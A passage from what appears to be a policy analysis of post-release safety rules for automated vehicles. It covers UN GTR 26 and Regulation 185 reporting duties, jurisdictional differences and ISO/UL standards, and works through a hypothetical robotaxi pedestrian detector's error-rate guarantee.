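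Comments by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, show where the draft of GTR 26 left room for interpretation. The draft required an independent review of the safety case but didn't specify the reviewer's qualifications or whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company. It also required manufacturers to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations but didn't specify how many scenarios were enough. The comments date from February, and WP.29 still had some wording to settle before June, so an assessor should check each point against the final text.

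The draft included an absolute requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions". The Alliance objected that no driving system can achieve this, because sensors can be blocked, vehicles need distance to stop and other people behave unpredictably. The operator's bound of 1 late detection per 1,000 encounters allows an average of one injury collision every ten months. A fleet can therefore stay within the bound and still break a rule of this kind, so the operator cannot use a valid guarantee as a defence after a collision.

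A guidance document should eventually explain what evidence authorities expect. It could be adopted in March 2027, two months after Regulation 185 could enter into force, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### What it has to report afterwards

According to Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, the UN rules require three kinds of report after release: timely notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on broader trends. Reportable events include collisions, driving outside the ODD, cybersecurity incidents, emergency manoeuvres and unauthorised modifications, according to Mondaq. The table gives the time limits from Mondaq's summary and two related entries from the Alliance's comments and California's rules.

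| Rule | Event | Time limit or interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN rules | Report of a critical event | "Promptly" |
| UN rules | Follow-up report, where required | 30 days |
| UN rules | Safety-performance data | Every year |
| GTR 26, February draft | Audit of the safety management system | Not specified |
| California | Fleet leaves or avoids an area when an emergency official orders it | Two minutes |

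These deadlines govern how soon a company must report or act. None of them sets a period over which performance is guaranteed, so an operator can meet them all without promising anything about next month's error rate.

The reports are also a slow way to discover that a detector has got worse. Even if the hypothetical fleet's rate of late detections doubled from 5 to 10 per 10,000, there would be a 30% chance that the fleet had no injuries to report that year. If the rate doubled just after the data cutoff for one annual report, the next report would come a year later, when four three-month windows had passed. The operator would detect the change through its own audit in just over a month.

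Bennett Jones doesn't list harmless late detections among the events it names, though a performance problem can be reportable in itself. GlobalAutoRegs records a change in draft guidance on such problems that would focus on losses of driving ability that pose an unreasonable risk or go "beyond expected variability or acceptable degradation", and would remove references to a reduction in safety margins. Suppose the robotaxi's rate rises from 5 to 8 per 10,000. It has lost more than half its margin but is still within its limit of 10, so the operator could call the loss acceptable. A guarantee helps because it states the acceptable level before the loss occurs, rather than leaving the company to decide afterwards what variation it expected.

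The standards organisation SAE proposed that a deviation should count as an unreasonable risk only after its frequency and severity have been analysed, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). That is sensible, but the result depends on the estimate of how often a late detection injures someone. At 8 late detections per 10,000 encounters, the fleet has 0.8 injury collisions per million encounters if 1 in 1,000 late detections injures someone, and 1.6 if 1 in 500 does. The detector's limit is 1 per million, so the risk counts as unreasonable only under the second estimate. An authority that receives only the conclusion can't tell which estimate the company used.

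Another proposal would have manufacturers analyse every occurrence after release, but the analysis need not lead to any correction. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) adds that a manufacturer could close an occurrence without carrying out every action it had identified. An assessor should therefore ask to see the closed occurrences and the reasons for closing them, because a low count of open ones may be falsely reassuring.

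### Systems that modify themselves

A heading in Bennett Jones's summary describes self-modifying AI as prohibited, but the text beneath it says only that the framework "assumes" the software will not learn in the vehicle in ways that change its driving in real time. An authority could enforce a prohibition but might not be able to enforce an assumption, so an assessor should check the exact wording in the legal text.

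The practical answer is the same for a guarantee. If each of the 200 taxis adjusted its own detector every night, the fleet would have 200 different detectors by morning, and the results of the 34,000 test encounters would not apply to any of them. Pooling the fleet's late detections would no longer measure the performance of one component. An operator that wanted such a system would have to guarantee the learning procedure, including the worst detector it could produce.

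Retraining at the developer's premises differs because every vehicle then receives the same new version. The UN rules require manufacturers to maintain processes for software updates. Discussion continues over how much of the approval an authority should reopen for a retrained model. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an AI management system that would cover data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. According to the summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), one stated advantage is that authorities would not have to repeat the approval for each model update.

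Certifying the update process instead of each update would save authorities a lot of work, but it doesn't show that a particular update is harmless. The retrained robot that drove into every blocked gap had a better average score than its predecessor. Authorities that take this approach need another way to find new failures, such as a list of encounters that the old version handled and the new one didn't.

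### The proposals of October 2026

Governments began discussing amendments before Regulation 185 had entered into force. For this second phase, GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2028 as the target for intermediate drafts and January 2029 as the latest date for final ones. An operator therefore can't rely on these proposals for guarantees it issues now.

The European Commission's paper of 2 October is the most relevant to a guarantee. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, manufacturers would need an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such a plan should cover events like the backlog of requests from Waymo's vehicles during the San Francisco power cut. A related British paper discusses possible requirements for how a vehicle must perform when expected remote support doesn't arrive.

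The Commission would also add leading indicators to the reports, though the study it cites compared crashes with normal driving and didn't test pedestrian detection. For the robotaxi, the authority could use an indicator such as late detections per 10,000 audited encounters, which would give it about 120 events a year to examine instead of an occasional injury. It would need to know how the operator chose the encounters to audit.

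The proposal would also link findings on the road to corrective action and to a review of the approval. This is the closest any of the proposals comes to an expiring guarantee. If late detections injured people more often than the operator had estimated, the authority could reconsider an approval based on the old limit. The summary doesn't say which findings would trigger a review or how long it could take, and those details will determine whether the link has any effect.

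The Commission also proposes thresholds for delta-V, the sudden change in a vehicle's speed during a crash, for every category of vehicle. Delta-V is useful for assessing collisions between vehicles but not collisions with pedestrians. If a 2,000 kg taxi hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 30 mph and the two move off together, the taxi slows by only about 1 mph, while the pedestrian may die. Reports on pedestrian collisions therefore need an injury criterion as well. The Alliance had complained that the draft's injury criterion, "medical attention", was so broad that it could include someone who buys a bandage. But pedestrian collisions are rare, and a broad criterion produces more cases to learn from.

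Britain's papers identify more basic problems in the new rules: a logically inconsistent definition of "critical occurrence", requirements with no matching assessment, and no provision for reactivating a system after someone has cleared a fault. The last gap matters for an operator that stops running its taxis in rain and later wants to resume.

### Duties for the vehicle and for its components

A detector does not get separate approval under these rules. The manufacturer is responsible for the driving system and has to pass requirements down to the detector's supplier. The safety-management duties extend to suppliers and software developers, but the Alliance notes that a carmaker may know little about the lower tiers of its supply chain. If the robotaxi operator buys its detector, the contract should state the bound and the conditions, and give the operator the right to see test data.

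In a paper, Britain and its vehicle approval agency have suggested that authorities approve a driving system as a separate technical unit, as they already do with some vehicle parts. A supplier could then have its system assessed once and sell it for several vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain and the agency also warn that requirements may be hard to split, that suppliers may withhold information, and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

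The definition of a late detection shows why splitting is hard. The taxi needs 37 metres to stop comfortably from 30 mph. A heavier van needs 43 metres, because it can brake comfortably at only 2.5 metres per second squared, compared with the taxi's 3. Detecting a pedestrian at 40 metres is therefore timely in the taxi and late in the van, although the detector performs identically in both. A component's certificate therefore has to state the speeds and braking it assumes.

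### How the main jurisdictions differ

The EU approves vehicles before sale. Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, requires a safety management system and sets criteria for judging the manufacturer's safety concept and test results, including those from simulation. According to EUR-Lex, the regulation is also meant to specify the in-use data that manufacturers report to approval authorities. The regulation has changed since 2022, and a consolidated version is dated 24 March 2026. An assessor should check which version a safety case cites and take any reporting deadlines from the current one.

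In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA investigates defects once the vehicles are on the road. Under a General Order, NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes on public roads that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance, so that it can identify those that need follow-up. In a 2026 notice, NHTSA asks the White House budget office to reinstate its approval of this data collection for three years, with fewer reporting requirements and a sharper focus on safety-critical information.

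Crash reports can't show a rate unless the company also reports how far its vehicles drove. Suppose two fleets each report 12 injury collisions in a year. One has 200 taxis that drove 12 million miles, so it is at its limit of one collision per million miles. The other has 50 taxis that drove 3 million miles, so its rate is four times as high. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to collect this mileage. It also wants companies to state in each report whether the vehicle had left its ODD, whether a relevant system had failed, and whether a remote worker was involved. An assessor could use the same details to test a guarantee's assumptions.

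NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, work zones and monitoring after deployment. The comment period runs to 31 July 2027 and may be extended.

California adds its own permits and conditions, and its motor vehicle department can narrow them quickly. Waymo, for example, lost access to the state's freeways in November 2026. Such a restriction immediately changes the domain of a guarantee. If the operator's figures combine freeway and city-street driving, it has to recalculate them for city streets alone.

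Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company responsible for how an automated vehicle drives. The government is still settling the safety principles under the Act and has rejected including a numerical target, so a company that wants to make a quantitative promise will have to set its own number.

German law makes the vehicle's keeper responsible for regularly maintaining the systems that autonomous driving depends on. Inspectors can find a scratched lens or a misaligned camera, but not a change in the streets, because they examine only the vehicle. A UN group on periodic inspections is still developing its approach to automated vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

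China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on the same day that the UN sent its notice. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, which can drive themselves within a limited domain, though Level 3 requires a person ready to take over. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative told the UN working party that the standard builds on the draft GTR but is more detailed.

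### What the standards ask for after release

International standards cover components in more detail than the law does, but they are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The main standards on operation have roughly the following scopes.

| Standard | Main subject | After release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 21448, clause 13 | The vehicle's intended function | Watch for hazards in the field, evaluate them and resolve them |
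| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI elements in the vehicle | Check that the AI element remains safe in operation and control changes to it |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for the whole product | Use indicators to test whether the case still holds, and revise it |

The arrival of electric scooters shows how these standards complement each other. Under ISO 21448, the developer treats the scooter as a possible triggering condition and asks whether the vehicle's response could hurt the rider. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developer examines the detector and finds that the training data contain no scooters. Under UL 4600, the developer reviews the safety case, where a claim such as "the detector recognises all common road users" is now false. A company could do the first two steps well without correcting that claim.

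ISO 21448 leaves developers to set their own acceptance criteria, and no clause in the table prescribes a late-detection rate or a guarantee window. An operator that says its detector "complies with ISO 21448" has described only the process it followed, so an assessor still needs the performance bound.

The newest guidance, ISO/TS 5083, covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems and includes activities after deployment, but the scope published by BSI exempts any system that was already in operation or development when the document came out. A large fleet may well run on an exempt system. Its operator can still follow the document, but an assessor shouldn't assume that the operator has done so.

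### Process rules and fixed thresholds

The strongest reason for regulating the process is that nobody yet knows what performance threshold to require. As the Alliance points out, NHTSA has written that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards on automated driving don't yet exist. A threshold that suits robotaxis in Phoenix might be too strict for a slow shuttle and too lenient outside a school. Fixed tests also become outdated. Detectors that mislabelled electric scooter riders would have kept passing a test written before the scooters appeared, whereas a duty to monitor continues after release.

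Consumer Reports argues that without independent assessment, a safety case can become a paper exercise, and the decision that a vehicle is safe enough "rests solely with the manufacturer". It wants NHTSA or an outside expert to check the claims. Its concern is greatest in the United States, where no authority approves the vehicle before deployment. In a type-approval system, an authority reviews the safety case but still needs the expertise to challenge it.

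The carmakers make a similar criticism. The Alliance says that regulating processes "does not establish a safety performance floor" and that the human-driver standard has no objective measure. But it also opposes review before deployment, and it wants the interim standard to be the absence of unreasonable risk, which is no easier to measure. Its proposals would remove a check without adding the floor it says is missing. Its stronger objection is that no jurisdiction can currently assess safety cases in the depth proposed in the draft, since an unqualified reviewer may approve a weak case as readily as a strong one.

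In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 79% of American adults strongly or somewhat supported a "vision test" to ensure that automated vehicles detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver does. Such a test could expose a poor detector, but a driving-test route with a few dozen crossings is far too short to show that a detector is late in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters.

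Regulators could require each operator to state its own error rate, domain and window, show how it derived them, and report when it misses them. This would be a middle course between prescribing a threshold and leaving the matter to the manufacturer. The operator would still choose the number, but outsiders could compare it with other operators' numbers and check whether the operator met it. Companies would resist publishing a figure that a plaintiff could quote in court. The Alliance already asks for protection against the use of internal safety analyses as admissions, and regulators might have to offer some protection of this kind to get candid figures.

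### Questions for an assessor

1. Which error does the bound count, and what calculation connects it to the harm that the whole vehicle may cause?
2. Which software release, sensors, streets and conditions does the guarantee cover, and do they match the current permit?
3. How many independent encounters support the bound, and how many of them involved children, darkness or rain?
4. Which assumptions would end the guarantee if they proved false, and who checks each one?
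5. If the error rate doubled tomorrow, how long would the operator take to notice, and how many people might be hurt meanwhile?
6. Why does the window end on its stated date and not a month earlier?
7. Who can restrict the fleet on the day of an alarm, and what evidence would let it return?
8. Who outside the company has examined the data, and what did they reject?
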